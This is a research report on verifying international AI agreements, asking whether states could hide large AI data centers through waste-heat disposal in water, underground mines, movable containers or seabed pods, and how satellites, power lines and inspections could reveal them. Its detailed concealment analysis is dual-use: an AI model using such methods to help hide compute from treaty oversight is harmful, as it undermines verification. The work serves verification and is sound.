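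A verifier could notice that only with an independent estimate of how much electricity the station generates. *Closing Gaps in Emissions Monitoring with Climate TRACE* (2025) describes a method that estimates generation from the visible water vapour above a plant. Only 4% of the world's fuel-burning plants have the structures this method requires, though they produce about 43% of the CO2 from such plants. Even where the method works, the verifier would also need true figures for the station's sales and an estimate accurate enough to reveal a 20% difference.

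Putting a data center beside heavy industry therefore avoids a suspicious grid connection but creates a discrepancy in the host's accounts, and the building and cooling equipment still need an explanation. It also narrows the search, because few factories use this much power and a verifier could examine each one. There are more power stations, but they are also on maps. At each site, the verifier could look for new buildings or cooling equipment that the host doesn't need, and ask to inspect them. The state might refuse in order to protect industrial secrets, so an agreement would need rules for inspecting a suspicious building without opening the whole plant.

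## Can the waste heat be hidden?

An operator who hid a data center's power supply would still have to get rid of its heat, and how well a sensor can detect that heat depends on where the operator releases it. Wasil and colleagues share the common view that the heat signatures of computing hardware are "difficult to mask", and they suggest that infrared imaging could reveal large sites even if they are visually concealed. But their list of evasion techniques includes pumping the heat into a large body of water.

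### Where 100 MW of heat can go

A site with 71 to 83 MW of IT power gives off about 100 MW of heat, whether it is above or below ground. Most operators release the heat into the air. Dry coolers work like a car radiator, with fans blowing outside air over thin tubes of warm water. Air-cooled chillers do the same but add a refrigeration step. According to Arizona State University's *Turning down the heat from data centers* (2026), air leaves this kind of equipment 8 to 14 °C warmer than the surrounding air.

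To carry away 100 MW at those temperatures, the fans have to move 6,000 to 10,000 cubic metres of air a second. If the air leaves at 5 metres a second, it needs openings with a total area of 1,200 to 2,000 square metres. An operator could put the fans under a roof or behind a wall, but the warm air would still need openings of about that size.

Evaporative cooling towers use water instead. Evaporating a kilogram of water takes about 2.45 megajoules, so removing 100 MW of heat takes 41 kg a second, or about 3,500 cubic metres a day. That is about as much as 3,000 American homes use, or enough to irrigate roughly 70 hectares of crops in summer. A local water company would notice a new customer of that size, but a verifier with only regional statistics for a farming area probably wouldn't. Bringing the water by road would take more than 100 tanker loads a day.

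Cooling towers can be harder to spot than dry coolers in a thermal image, because on a hot, dry day the damp air leaving a tower can be cooler than the air around it. In cold weather, the damp air is warmer than its surroundings, and its moisture condenses into a white plume visible in ordinary satellite photographs.

Heat released into a river or the sea can leave much less trace. Warming a cubic metre of water by 1 °C takes 4.2 megajoules, so a river flowing at 100 cubic metres a second absorbs 420 MW for each degree it warms. Adding 100 MW of heat would warm it by about 0.24 °C, which is hard to distinguish from natural day-to-day changes.

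But the heat takes time to spread through the whole river. If the cooling water returns to the river 10 °C warmer, the outfall discharges 2.4 cubic metres a second. After mixing with four times its volume of river water, the discharge is still 2 °C warmer than the river. eoPortal's *HotSat / SatVu* includes a thermal image of an English refinery that shows warm water from a side channel mixing with a cooler river. The image came from a camera trial on an aircraft at 2,400 metres, so it was much sharper than one from orbit would be.

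A thermal camera measures only the water's surface temperature, so a deep outfall in a strong current would be harder to find. The verifier could look for the pumps and pipes, or for open water on a frozen river. A small lake would hide the heat poorly because its surface would have to warm up to release the heat to the air. If each square metre of water loses about 35 watts for every degree of warming, a lake needs nearly 3 square kilometres of surface to release 100 MW while warming by 1 °C.

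The operator could also sell the heat to a district heating network, which pipes hot water to homes and offices. Waste heat from a data center has a fairly low temperature, but *District heating utilizing waste heat of a data center* models heat pumps that could raise it to as much as 120 °C. Spencer (2026), in *Data Center Waste Heat Recovery*, reports that a growing number of projects heat nearby buildings this way. The heat then escapes through thousands of roofs and windows, and a satellite could not distinguish it from the heat that boilers used to supply.

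Such a site would be hardest to hide in summer. Data centers produce heat steadily all year, while buildings' demand for heating is often seasonal, according to ACEEE, an American energy efficiency group. So the site would need enough coolers of its own to handle most of the heat in summer, when a verifier could look for them. The heating network's managers would also know they were burning less fuel.

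### Detecting the heat of a known site

The table compares three instruments that take thermal infrared images from orbit. *HeatMat* (2026), a study of city temperatures, gives Landsat's resolution and 16-day revisit interval. ESA's *About HotSat-1* describes the first satellite of SatVu, a British company that sells thermal images.

| Instrument | Width of one pixel | Wavelengths | Smallest temperature difference | Time between images |
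| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Landsat 8 and 9 | 100 m | 10.6–12.5 micrometres | 0.4 °C | 16 days each, 8 days together |
| ECOSTRESS | About 70 m | 8–12.5 micrometres | 0.3 °C | A few days, at varying hours |
| SatVu's HotSat-1 | 3.5 m looking straight down, 6.8 m at an angle of 45° | 4.5–5 micrometres by day, 3.7–5 at night | Under 2 °C | 1 to 2 days |

ECOSTRESS is a NASA instrument on the International Space Station. The sensitivities given for it and for Landsat are design requirements, and both have done better in orbit. Both instruments measure the long wavelengths at which everyday surfaces radiate most strongly. SatVu's cameras use shorter wavelengths, which let a small satellite take sharper images but include some reflected sunlight. A filter reduces this sunlight during the day.

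Resolution matters more than sensitivity for finding a small heat source. Suppose an exhaust 10 metres square is 20 °C warmer than the ground around it. It fills 1% of a 100-metre Landsat pixel. The sensor records the average for the whole pixel, which is only 0.2 °C warmer than it would be without the exhaust. With 3.5-metre pixels, any pixel that lies entirely inside the exhaust shows the full 20 °C difference.

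The coolers of a whole 100 MW site are easier to detect. If their fans cover 1,500 square metres and are 10 °C warmer than their surroundings, a Landsat pixel that contained all of them would be 1.5 °C warmer. Landsat can measure that difference, but on a sunny day roofs and car parks differ from grass by far more. Coolers also tend to stand in long rows, which would spread the extra heat over several pixels. In a SatVu image, the temperature difference between the same rows and their surroundings would be about five times the smallest difference the camera can detect.

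A thermal image is better at showing which coolers are running than how many megawatts they remove. Air is nearly transparent at these wavelengths, so the camera mostly records the fans and tubes that the exhaust has warmed. Their temperature depends partly on fan speed, and the same 100 MW could leave in air that is 8 °C or 14 °C warmer than its surroundings. Bare metal also radiates weakly, so it can look cold even when it is warm. According to eoPortal, some dark shapes that looked cold in the aircraft trials were probably buildings with metal roofs.

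SatVu's best-known image of a computing site shows a large bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas. The company said the heat from rooftop chillers, transformers and electrical yards made clear which parts of the site were active and which were dormant (SatVu, 2025). That is plausible given the camera's resolution, but the interpretation comes from the company selling the images, and its announcement includes no temperatures or power readings to check it against.

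The company also described the image as showing "near-real-time activity", although it had no working satellite at the time. Payload's *SatVu Plans to Target Data Center Market with HotSat-2* confirms that the image came from HotSat-1, which failed in December 2023. The image was therefore about two years old when SatVu published it.

SatVu launched HotSat-2 on 30 March 2026 (SatVu, 2026). *First light, real insight* (SatVu, 2026) reports that the satellite imaged a Cuban refinery on 25 April, two days before the government announced the first refined products from domestic crude. This is better evidence for a verifier because the image came before the official statement, but SatVu already knew about the refinery and chose to photograph it.

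Drones can get closer than satellites. SynMax flew one over a new data center in New Jersey and found it still cold. It also flew a drone over OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene and found all the cooling equipment warm. SynMax called this "definitive evidence of live AI workloads" on a particular model of Nvidia chip. Warm coolers are good evidence that the computers were running, but not of what the computers were doing or who made the computers.

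### Do data centers warm the land around them?

If a data center measurably warmed the land for kilometres around, a verifier could search for it with free, low-resolution satellite data. Marinoni, Cambria and colleagues (2026) reported warming on that scale in *The data heat island effect*. They used land temperatures from 2004 to 2024, measured by NASA's MODIS instrument and processed to a resolution of 500 metres. They selected 8,472 data centers outside dense urban areas from a database of more than 11,000, and compared the temperature at each site after the data center opened with the average over the preceding months or years.

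The land was an average of 2.07 °C warmer after a data center opened, with increases ranging from 0.3 to 9.1 °C. The average increase was still 1 °C at 4.5 km, and the researchers could detect some warming up to 10 km away. They attributed the warming to the data centers' activity, but did not compare these locations with the sites of new warehouses or factories.

That comparison matters because replacing a field with a building warms the surface even if no equipment is running. The blogger Andy Masley calculates that if roofs and paving are 20 °C warmer than grass, 25,000 square metres of them, a normal area for a data center and its car park, would raise the average for a 500-metre pixel by 2 °C. Judge (2026) makes the same objection in *Data centers face new scrutiny over heat island effect*, written for the Uptime Institute, a data center industry body. He adds that most of the sites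 were small, around 10 to 20 MW, and that operators power them up gradually, which does not fit an abrupt rise in temperature.

The waste heat is also far too small to explain the result. By Masley's figures, an outdoor surface loses at least 10 watts per square metre for each degree of warming. Keeping a circle with a radius of 4.5 km 1 °C warmer would therefore take more than 600 MW, even if all the heat went into the ground. A 20 MW site produces about a thirtieth of that, and most of its heat rises into the air.

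Masley admits that he can't explain why the warming appears suddenly when a site opens, even though a building goes up over many months. The opening dates in the database may be unreliable, but he has no way to check them. Whatever the cause, the study does not give a verifier a way to find waste heat. If the critics are right, it mostly detected new buildings, which Sentinel-2 shows much more sharply.

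The Arizona researchers measured air temperature instead, using sensors on cars driven simultaneously upwind and downwind of four Phoenix-area sites of 36 to 169 MW. Arizona State University reports that the downwind air was 0.7 to 0.9 °C warmer on average and 2.2 °C at most. They could detect the difference up to about 500 metres from a site's edge. An inspector could use this method to check a suspect building, but only with permission to drive that close.

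### Telling a data center from other industry

Many industrial sites give off as much heat as a large data center. SatVu also hopes to sell thermal images for monitoring blast furnaces and cement kilns, according to *SatVu maps crypto miners' heat from space in Texas* (Lagonsin, 2026). Furnaces and kilns are much hotter than anything at a data center. A data center's coolers look like rows of nearly identical, mildly warm boxes. A verifier who saw 100 MW of such coolers and no furnace, kiln or boiler would have good reason to suspect computers.

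Comparing day and night temperatures could also help identify a data center. A dark roof might be 30 °C warmer than the air at midday and a little colder than the air before dawn. A dry cooler at a data center in constant use should stay about 10 °C warmer than the air at both times. HotSat-1's orbit suited this comparison because it took the satellite over most places shortly after midnight and shortly after midday. Night images are also easier to interpret because sunlight no longer warms the background.

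Comparing heat output across seasons and times of day would rule out more buildings. Offices need less air conditioning at night and in winter, and heating boilers run little in summer. A site whose coolers run as hard on a January night as on a July afternoon is probably cooling machines rather than people.

This reasoning follows from the physics, but it needs testing on real sites before a verifier could rely on it. An inspectorate could take thermal images of declared data centers and ordinary factories and measure how often the method misclassified them. Bitcoin mines, which use similar cooling, would almost certainly be mistaken for data centers, and some chemical plants and cold-storage warehouses might be too.

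### Searching a whole country

One high-resolution thermal satellite covers very little ground in a day. ESA lists HotSat-1's capacity as 200 scenes a day, each 4.5 by 3.5 km, or about 3,150 square kilometres. At that rate, imaging a country the size of China once would have taken more than eight years, even under clear skies. SatNews' *SatVu Releases HotSat-3 First Light Images as Thermal Demand Rises* (2026) reports that a third satellite has begun returning images. Two satellites with HotSat-1's capacity would need about four years.

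Landsat covers the same territory every eight days, but at 100-metre resolution the country fills 960 million pixels. If a program wrongly flagged one pixel in a million as a possible data center, each full search would produce almost 1,000 false alarms. The program would also miss sites whose coolers were too small or too spread out to warm a whole pixel noticeably.

Companies are trying to combine sharp images with wide coverage. SatVu plans to have ten satellites by the end of 2029, according to Payload's *SatVu Positions Thermal Imaging as the Missing EO Layer* (2026). Ten satellites working at HotSat-1's rate could image China in about ten months of clear weather. Hydrosat (2026), another thermal imaging company, has announced a group of satellites called Osiris that would provide daily images with high resolution and broad coverage. If Osiris performs as advertised, searching a whole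 country for heat would become much more practical, though the verifier would still have to distinguish data centers from factories.

Cloud slows any such search because thermal infrared doesn't pass through it. The reseller UP42's product page, *SatVu*, requires customers placing a standard order to accept at least 25% cloud cover, although SatVu's own *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) promises oversight "regardless of weather". The World Meteorological Organization lists SatVu's camera as sensitive to cloud and affected by sunlight, and its *HotSat Imager* rates the camera only "fair" for measuring land temperature.

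If the verifier already suspects a site, cloud will usually delay a usable image rather than prevent one. If the sky is clear on one day in three, a satellite that passes every one or two days will get a usable image every three to six days on average. In a rainy season with one clear day in ten, the average wait is ten to twenty days. A large training run lasts months, so the verifier should still get several images. Wind is a smaller problem because it cools warm surfaces, which reduces their contrast with the surroundings but doesn't remove it.

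The operator could try to avoid the satellite by storing heat until it had passed. Storing 100 MW of heat for 12 hours would take about 103,000 cubic metres of water, enough to fill 41 Olympic swimming pools, if the water warmed by 10 °C. The tanks would be another large structure to explain, and the coolers would have to release heat twice as fast for the rest of the day. A shorter pause would need less storage, but it would work only while the operator could predict every pass. Payload reports that SatVu's ten satellites should eventually image one place up to 20 times a day.

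A verifier can already use thermal images effectively by choosing where to look. Suppose other evidence, such as new substations, narrowed the search in a country to 5,000 places that could supply a large data center. One satellite with HotSat-1's capacity could photograph them all in 25 clear days, and again at night in another 25. The images would reveal large air-cooled sites, but could miss a site that released its heat through a deep outfall. For places beside a large river or the sea, the verifier would also need to look for intake pipes and pumping stations, or ask to measure the water.

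## Does putting it underground help?

Satellite images won't show the building if a data center is underground, and they may not show cooling fans either if deep water carries the heat away. But the computers still use as much electricity and give off as much heat as they would above ground, and the operator has to dig the space or take over an existing one.

### Existing underground data centers

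Companies already run data centers below ground, mainly for security. District Energy's *Bunkers, Mines, and Caverns* (2026) describes them as a small but growing niche, largely in retired mines and bunkers in North America and Northern Europe. Pionen, one of the best known, occupies a civil defence bunker 30 metres beneath Stockholm. The bunker dates from 1943, according to Miller's *Inside the World of Underground Data Bunkers* (2026).

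Lefdal Mine Datacenter, on the west coast of Norway, is much larger. 3i Infrastructure, an investment company that agreed in March 2026 to buy a majority stake, reports 37 MW in operation and 43 MW under construction. The floor area in the table comes from DCD's *Data mining* (2025), a trade journalist's account of a visit. The figures for Pennsylvania come from Iron Mountain's *Western Pennsylvania Data Center*.

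| Site | Space underground | Power |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lefdal, Norway | 120,000 m² in a former olivine mine | 37 MW operating, 43 MW under construction |
| Iron Mountain, Pennsylvania | 31,000 m² in a former limestone mine | 15.5 MW |
| Tencent, Guizhou, China | More than 30,000 m² in five tunnels | Perhaps 15 to 25 MW |

The power figure for Tencent's tunnels is a rough estimate. Xinhua's *China turns ancient caves into big data treasury* (2023) reports that the tunnels can hold a sixth of the site's 300,000 servers. The estimate assumes that each server uses 300 to 500 watts.

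These sites are all much smaller than the largest AI data centers. Lefdal's 37 MW is about 4% of the IT power at Colossus 2. Even in Norway, Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Norway* describes a surface site with 42 MW of IT power, and OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate Norway* describes plans for another with 230 MW.

Still, a mine of this size could hold a lot of computing power. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Narvik Norway* projects that a surface site will support 265,000 H100e with 92 MW of IT power by the end of 2026. That is about 0.35 kW per H100e, less than half the figure at Colossus 2. With the same hardware, 80 MW of IT power would support 230,000 H100e, more than ten times the number Parshall calculated for a training run of 10<sup>27</sup> operations.

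Much bigger underground sites exist only as proposals. An American company founded in 2026 says its design could fit 1,000 MW of IT power into 12 hectares without using the grid or the municipal water supply (Salivio, 2026, *Renaissance unveils subterranean data centre design*). Its performance figures are design targets that nobody has tested in the field.

### What still reaches the surface

Lefdal's computers are 700 metres inside a mountain, and an executive told DCD, "we're hidden". An imagery analyst would not see most of the equipment that identifies a data center. The site uses cold water from a fjord instead of rooftop coolers. One level of the mine has 12 heat exchangers that can together remove 90 MW of heat, but an analyst cannot count them in satellite images. Datacenter Forum's *Lefdal Mine Datacenter expand power capacity with 60 MW* reports that the operator even put its new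 transformers in separate halls inside the mountain to protect them from intruders and drones.

The mine still had to connect to the regional 132,000-volt network to raise its supply from 20 to 80 MW. An analyst who found such a line could estimate the most power it could deliver, though not how much the computers were using. If the last stretch ran through a tunnel, the analyst could look for where the line left the network.

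A state could try to put the power station underground too. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says that American naval reactors produce from tens of megawatts to the low hundreds, and describes covertly setting up hundreds of megawatts as feasible for a state, though not easy. But a reactor that supplied 100 MW of electricity would also give off about 200 MW of heat, so the site would have to get rid of about 300 MW of heat in total, compared with 100 MW from the data center alone.

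Air cooling would be hard to hide underground because 100 MW needs 6,000 to 10,000 cubic metres of air a second. Tencent's tunnels have five entrances about 15 metres high, according to DCD's *Tencent plans huge bomb shelter data center in Guizhou*. If they are also 15 metres wide, the air would have to leave through all five at 5 to 9 metres a second, and fresh air would need other openings. Water that warms by 10 °C could carry the same heat through one pipe about 1.2 metres across. An underground site cooled by water from the sea or a deep lake is therefore much harder to spot than one cooled by air.

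A water-cooled underground site still needs ventilation. Staff need fresh air, and diesel generators need air to burn fuel and a way to discharge exhaust. *There's A Big Problem With Building Data Centers Underground* (Fadilpasic, 2026) describes air quality as the biggest difficulty of working below ground, because operators need costly systems to control humidity and ventilation. The shafts can be much smaller than those of an air-cooled site, but they still have to open at the surface.

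People and equipment also have to get in. Miller notes that a single road leads to the Pennsylvania mine. This makes the mine easier to guard, but it would also let a verifier watch one road instead of a whole perimeter.

### How much rock has to come out

Lefdal's plans give a rough idea of the space that 100 MW needs. The operator intends to fit 200 MW into 120,000 square metres, so 100 MW would take about 60,000. The data halls are 12 metres high, so the volume would be at least 60,000 × 12, or about 720,000 cubic metres.

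A state could dig less by using a tighter layout. Each hall at Lefdal provides at least 10 MW and has up to 800 square metres of computer space per floor. Ten such halls would take up 96,000 cubic metres, but a real site would also need room for corridors, pumps and transformers. The table assumes that rock weighs 2.7 tonnes per cubic metre and takes up 50% more space once broken.

| For 100 MW | Ten halls and nothing else | Lefdal's planned layout |
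| --- | --- | --- |
| Floor area | 8,000 m² | 60,000 m² |
| Rock removed | 96,000 m³ | 720,000 m³ |
| Weight of rock | 260,000 tonnes | 1.9 million tonnes |
| Volume of spoil | 140,000 m³ | 1.1 million m³ |
| Area of a heap 10 metres high | 1.4 hectares | 11 hectares |
| Loads for a 30-tonne truck | 8,600 | 65,000 |

With Lefdal's layout, the heap would cover slightly more ground than the whole 100 MW site in Ajman. Trucks would have to remove about 90 loads a day for two years. Free Sentinel-2 images would show a new heap of that size, and probably the smaller one too.

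A state could avoid most of this digging by using an existing mine, as most commercial operators do, partly to save money. A bunker developer quoted in Semafor's *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war* says new hardened space underground costs twice as much as a surface building. But large mines are usually on maps, and Fadilpasic notes that few have both a power source nearby and the necessary connections. A verifier could list the mines close to high-voltage lines and check each for new cables, pipes or ventilation.

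A data center in an operating mine would be harder to detect, because the mine already produces spoil, has a power supply and moves heavy trucks every day. The verifier would have to notice that the mine was removing more rock or using more electricity than its output required.

### Why the rock can't absorb the heat

Underground rock can't absorb the waste heat fast enough. It stays cool all year and can hold a great deal of heat, but heat spreads through it too slowly.

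A 100 MW data center releases 3.2 × 10<sup>15</sup> joules of heat in a year. Warming a cubic metre of typical rock by 1 °C takes about 2.2 million joules, so warming it by 20 °C takes 44 million. Storing the whole year's heat with that temperature rise would take 72 million cubic metres of rock, a cube about 415 metres on a side. Each further year of operation would require the same volume again.

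The heat would not reach most of that rock. The distance that heat travels by conduction is roughly

distance = √(thermal diffusivity × time)

where thermal diffusivity measures how quickly a temperature change spreads through a material. For hard rock it is about 1.2 millionths of a square metre per second, which gives a distance of 6 metres in a year. Because the distance grows with the square root of time, heat takes about a century to travel 60 metres. Travelling the 200 metres from the middle of the cube to its sides would take about a thousand years.

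The same physics limits how much heat the cavern's walls can absorb. If the operator keeps the walls 20 °C warmer than the rock was originally, the average for each square metre over a period is

heat absorbed = 2 × conductivity × 20 °C ÷ √(π × thermal diffusivity × time)

Rock with a conductivity of 2.6 watts per metre per degree would absorb an average of about 10 watts per square metre over the first year. A cavern with 60,000 square metres of floor might have 200,000 square metres of rock surface, including the walls and ceiling. That surface would absorb about 2 MW, or 2% of the data center's 100 MW of heat, and less each year as the nearby rock warmed up. Absorbing all 100 MW for the first year would take about 10 square kilometres of rock surface.

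Underground water can help absorb the heat, but still water warms up quickly. The Pennsylvania data center uses a lake inside the mine for cooling. Better Buildings Solution Center's *Iron Mountain Data Centers*, a US Energy Department page, gives the lake's area as 35 acres, while the operator says 100. If the lake averages 5 metres deep, it could absorb 100 MW of heat for three to ten days before warming by 10 °C, or the site's own 15.5 MW for three to nine weeks. A lake can cool a data center for years only if cold water keeps flowing in or the heat escapes some other way.

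The operator of an underground 100 MW site still has to carry nearly all the heat to the surface, or to water that flows to the surface, so the verifier can look for it with the methods already described for surface sites. Building underground gives the operator more choice over where the heat comes out, because pipes or tunnels can carry it some distance from the computers.

### Watching a dig at Natanz and Matiran

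Lewis writes in *How did commercial satellite imagery help us solve the Matiran mystery?* that builders normally make large underground facilities by cut-and-cover, which means digging a large hole, constructing the building inside it and covering it with earth. Iran built its underground uranium enrichment plant at Natanz this way. Until the hole is covered, a satellite can photograph the whole layout, including the size of the halls. The other method is to tunnel sideways into a mountain, as Iran did near Qom. This hides the layout, but the entrances, excavated rock and access roads remain visible.

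Iran later built a new centrifuge assembly hall inside a mountain just south of the Natanz plant. Defense One's *How AI Is Revealing the Secrets of Iran’s Nascent Centrifuge Factory* describes how analysts from CISAC, a security research center at Stanford University, followed the work without seeing inside. They dated the start of construction to between 30 August and 14 September 2020. Software counted the vehicles in a car park outside the main site and in a construction support area to the south, using 84 satellite images taken between May 2018 and May 2021. The number of vehicles rose ninefold in the three months after construction began.

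The vehicle count fell in the spring of 2021, while workers hardened the roads and built a new car park. The analysts concluded that construction was mostly over and that equipping the hall would take another 18 to 24 months. A verifier could use the same method to follow work on an underground data center. But the analysts were studying a new project beside one of the most closely watched nuclear sites in the world. Vehicle counts measure how busy a place is, so if the analysts had found the hall by chance, they could not have used the counts to work out what it was for.

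The Matiran case shows how imagery can weaken a false accusation. Someone had alleged that Iran built a secret underground centrifuge plant at Matiran between 2004 and 2008. The site is flat, so the builders would have needed cut-and-cover. Lewis and colleagues examined many images from those years and found no large hole and little or no construction. They also found no ventilation structures and no sign of the substation they would have expected.

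The accusers had also supplied a photograph of a heavy door. The analysts traced the photograph to the manufacturer's warehouse, partly by matching windows in the full picture to a building in satellite images. Lewis concludes only that the imagery raised serious doubts about the accusation, because a builder can camouflage vents and substations, although camouflaging a site during construction is much harder.

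The same check should work better for a large data center. A 100 MW site needs far more electricity and cooling than a small centrifuge plant, so the absence of both would be stronger evidence that no such site was there. It would not rule out a 1 MW computer room in a basement.

Some underground sites have stayed out of public view for a long time. FAS's *Elusive Chinese submarine cave* reports that a Chinese naval base existed for nearly three decades before the public could see it in commercial images. For most of that time, no commercial satellite was sharp enough to show it, and governments with their own satellites may have known about it all along. Still, the case suggests that sites built before good image archives begin could be missed.

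### Ground movement, vibrations and gravity

Sensors can also detect some of the physical effects of digging. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that intelligence agencies already use geophysical methods to find underground construction, but that these methods may be unable to tell a data center from other underground works. The estimates below use the larger cavern of 720,000 cubic metres.

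Radar satellites can measure ground movement by comparing the phase of the echoes (the position of the returning wave in its cycle) on successive passes. The Sentinel-1 satellites use waves about 5.5 cm long. Because the signal travels down and back, ground that moves 2.8 cm towards or away from the satellite shifts the echo by a full cycle. Digging in soft ground typically makes the surface sink by around 1% of the volume removed. For this cavern that is 7,200 cubic metres, which would lower the surface by about 3 cm if spread over a quarter of a square kilometre. Radar can detect that over bare or built-up ground, but growing crops and trees make the echoes hard to compare. A cavern deep in strong rock might cause no measurable sinking. Pumping groundwater also makes the ground sink, so a verifier would need other evidence of digging.

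Blasting sends vibrations through the ground. If each blast broke 320 cubic metres of rock, the builders would need about 2,250 blasts, or three a day for two years. Nearby seismometers would record a regular series of small shocks from one place. A distant network might miss them, and in a mining region they would look like ordinary mining. Tunnel-boring machines avoid blasting, and their vibrations are harder to detect from far away. Fadilpasic points out that expanding an underground data center means more drilling or blasting, so each expansion would give the verifier another chance to notice.

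A cavern also slightly weakens gravity above it, because air has replaced rock. Under 100 metres of rock, this one would reduce gravity at the surface by about 0.6 parts per million. A portable instrument on the ground can detect changes about a hundred times smaller, though natural variations in the rock could mask the effect. From an aircraft a kilometre up, the reduction would be about 0.01 parts per million, far too small for typical airborne instruments to detect. Gravity measurements are therefore useful to inspectors who can walk over a suspected site, but not for searching a country from above.

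### The speculation about Beijing Military City

In January 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that the Chinese military was building a complex about 30 km south-west of Beijing, which American intelligence believed would be a wartime command center. AsiaNews (2025) puts its area at at least 600 hectares. Global Construction Review's *China building ‘doomsday fortress’ 10 times bigger than Pentagon* reports that satellite images showed excavations and that more than 100 cranes were at work.

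Analysts disagree about what lies under the complex. Newsmax's *US Intel* (2025) quotes Renny Babiarz, a former US government imagery analyst, who saw signs of "several possible underground facilities" that passageways might connect. Xataka On's *Satellite Imagery Reveals the Scale of China’s Military Ambitions* reports that some experts doubt the terrain suits bunkers. The article says the complex could instead be an administrative center or a training base.

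Webster argues in *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program* that the complex would be a good place to hide a data center for developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. The complex's military purpose would explain the heavy security, and the site has room for the single large campus that suits conventional training. Nearby Qinglong Lake could cool the computers and partly mask their heat. Webster is a senior fellow at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, but was writing in a personal capacity.

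These are reasons the site would suit a data center, but they are not evidence that anyone has put one there. Webster reports finding no public evidence of large-scale AI computing at the site after a "preliminary, non-specialist review". Webster fairly adds that the Chinese government would try to conceal any evidence, but the lack of evidence still doesn't support the theory.

The lake could not hide the heat of a very large data center. A lake as big as the entire 600-hectare complex would warm by almost 5 °C if it absorbed 1,000 MW, assuming its surface loses 35 watts per square metre for each degree of warming. A verifier could look for this warming and for the site's power lines. The site would need about ten high-voltage lines like the one for a 100 MW data center, or fewer lines at a much higher voltage.

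A 10 MW data center could be hard to identify inside an underground military command center. The command center needs its own generators, cooling and communications, so outsiders would have no obvious way to notice that some of them served AI chips. The military would also have a strong reason to refuse an inspection. Satellites can easily find the construction at such a site, but establishing what the underground rooms contain would probably take a human source or an agreed form of access.

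### Inspecting a mine

A state could also hide computers underground at a site it has declared. Lefdal uses only one of its six mine levels for computing, according to 3i Infrastructure. If a state declared one level of such a mine and filled another with AI chips, the hidden computers would share an entrance, power line and water supply with the declared ones.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests borrowing design information verification from the International Atomic Energy Agency, so that inspectors can check that a data center has no hidden rooms. In a mine, they would have to survey the unused levels as well as the computer halls, then seal the unused levels or return to check them. They could also compare the electricity entering the mine with the amount the declared chips should need. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that this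 comparison is difficult when a site mixes old and new chips, or AI with other computing. The comparison would be most useful against a large hidden level. At a site that declared 40 MW, an extra 40 MW would double the electricity use, while an extra 1 MW could pass as a small error in the estimate.

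## Could it be put at sea, under water or in movable containers?

Seawater can cool an underground data center, so an operator might instead put the computers in the sea. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) is the most detailed study of whether a state could hide a large AI data center this way. It concludes that a rich and determined state could, but that hiding one on land would be much easier.

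### Existing underwater data centers

Microsoft was the first to test an underwater data center. Its Project Natick put one rack of servers in 11 metres of water off California in 2015, then a much larger vessel on the seabed off Orkney, Scotland, in 2018. According to Microsoft's *Project Natick*, the second vessel was 12.2 metres long, held 864 servers in 12 racks and used 240 kW. It went from factory to operation in less than 90 days and was designed to run for up to five years without maintenance.

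Microsoft raised the vessel after two years. Fewer than 1% of its servers had failed, about an eighth of the rate on land, which the company attributed to the dry nitrogen inside and having no people there to bump into things. But the servers contained no GPUs, so the result is weak evidence about AI hardware. Microsoft ended the project in 2024.

The Chinese company Highlander runs the only commercial underwater data centers. Off the island of Hainan, it plans to install 100 pods in three phases (Wang and Chen, 2025, *Data hubs advance digital economy*). By February 2025 it had installed two commercial modules there, about 35 metres down, with roughly 400 servers each. Its newer site, 10 km off Shanghai, takes electricity directly from an offshore wind farm (China Daily, 2026, *Waves with world's first wind power undersea data center*). The planned capacity is 24 MW, but the first phase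 is a single 2.3 MW module (Zhang, 2026, *World's First 'Offshore Wind Direct-Linked' Underwater Data Center Goes Online in Shanghai*). If all 2.3 MW went to recent AI chips, it would support about 2,700 H100e. Teague and colleagues largely leave the Shanghai site out of their analysis because the structure is not completely under water.

Larger projects exist only as plans. The American company DeepGreen wants to put 66 pods in Cook Inlet, Alaska, with tidal turbines supplying 100 MW. It has applied for a preliminary permit, which would not authorise construction, according to TechSpot's *Underwater data centers are heading for waters that endangered whales call home* (2026).

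### A cluster of 100,000 H100e on the seabed

Teague and colleagues ask what it would take to train a model on 100,000 H100e under water. They assume 150 MW for that many H100s and allow up to 200 MW for denser hardware. At 2 MW per pod, the cluster needs 75 to 100 pods. With 15 to 30 metres between the centres of neighbouring pods, each pod takes up 225 to 900 square metres, and the cluster covers 1.7 to 9 hectares.

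Power and cooling are not expected to be a problem for a data center at sea or under water. Submarine cables already carry thousands of megawatts between countries, and seawater cools better than air.

The number of pods depends heavily on how much power each pod is assumed to handle and which chips are assumed. Nobody has independently verified a fully submerged 2 MW pod, and at Natick's 240 kW per pod the cluster would need 625 to 833 pods. The power figure is for old chips, though, and recent ones would need only 85 MW, or 43 pods of 2 MW.

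The area in the study may be too small. DeepGreen's application for a second project, in Maine, covers 400 acres (162 hectares), with turbines supplying 51 MW. The Maine Monitor reports that the US energy regulator asked why the project needed so much space for turbine wakes, diluting the heat and maintenance access. The turbines probably account for much of the space, but DeepGreen has a real site in mind and is asking for at least 18 times the area in the study.

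### Heat in moving water

A satellite can't see a pod 35 metres down, but it might detect warmer water at the surface. A current spreads the heat through more water, so the faster the current, the smaller the warming. Teague and colleagues calculate how fast it has to be for the warming to disappear into natural variation:

current speed = heat released ÷ (heat capacity of seawater × temperature rise × width of the cluster × depth of the mixed layer)

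The calculation assumes that a cluster 100 metres wide releases 200 MW of heat into a layer of water 10 metres deep. That depth is typical of summer, when warm surface water mixes little with the colder water below. A current of 0.17 metres per second, slower than a gentle walk, would limit the temperature rise to 0.3 °C, the low end of natural variation in the calmer ocean basins. Currents off open coasts are usually faster than that.

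Pods would be hardest to hide in calm water, where they would be easiest to install. In a lake or sheltered inlet with a current of 0.005 metres per second, 150 MW of heat would warm the surface by about 0.7 °C, or 2.4 °C in summer.

Most of the inputs to this calculation make the heat easier to detect. If the heat mixed through all 35 metres of water, a current of 0.05 metres per second would be enough to hide it. In summer, the slightly warmed water might not reach the surface, because the water above it would still be warmer and lighter.

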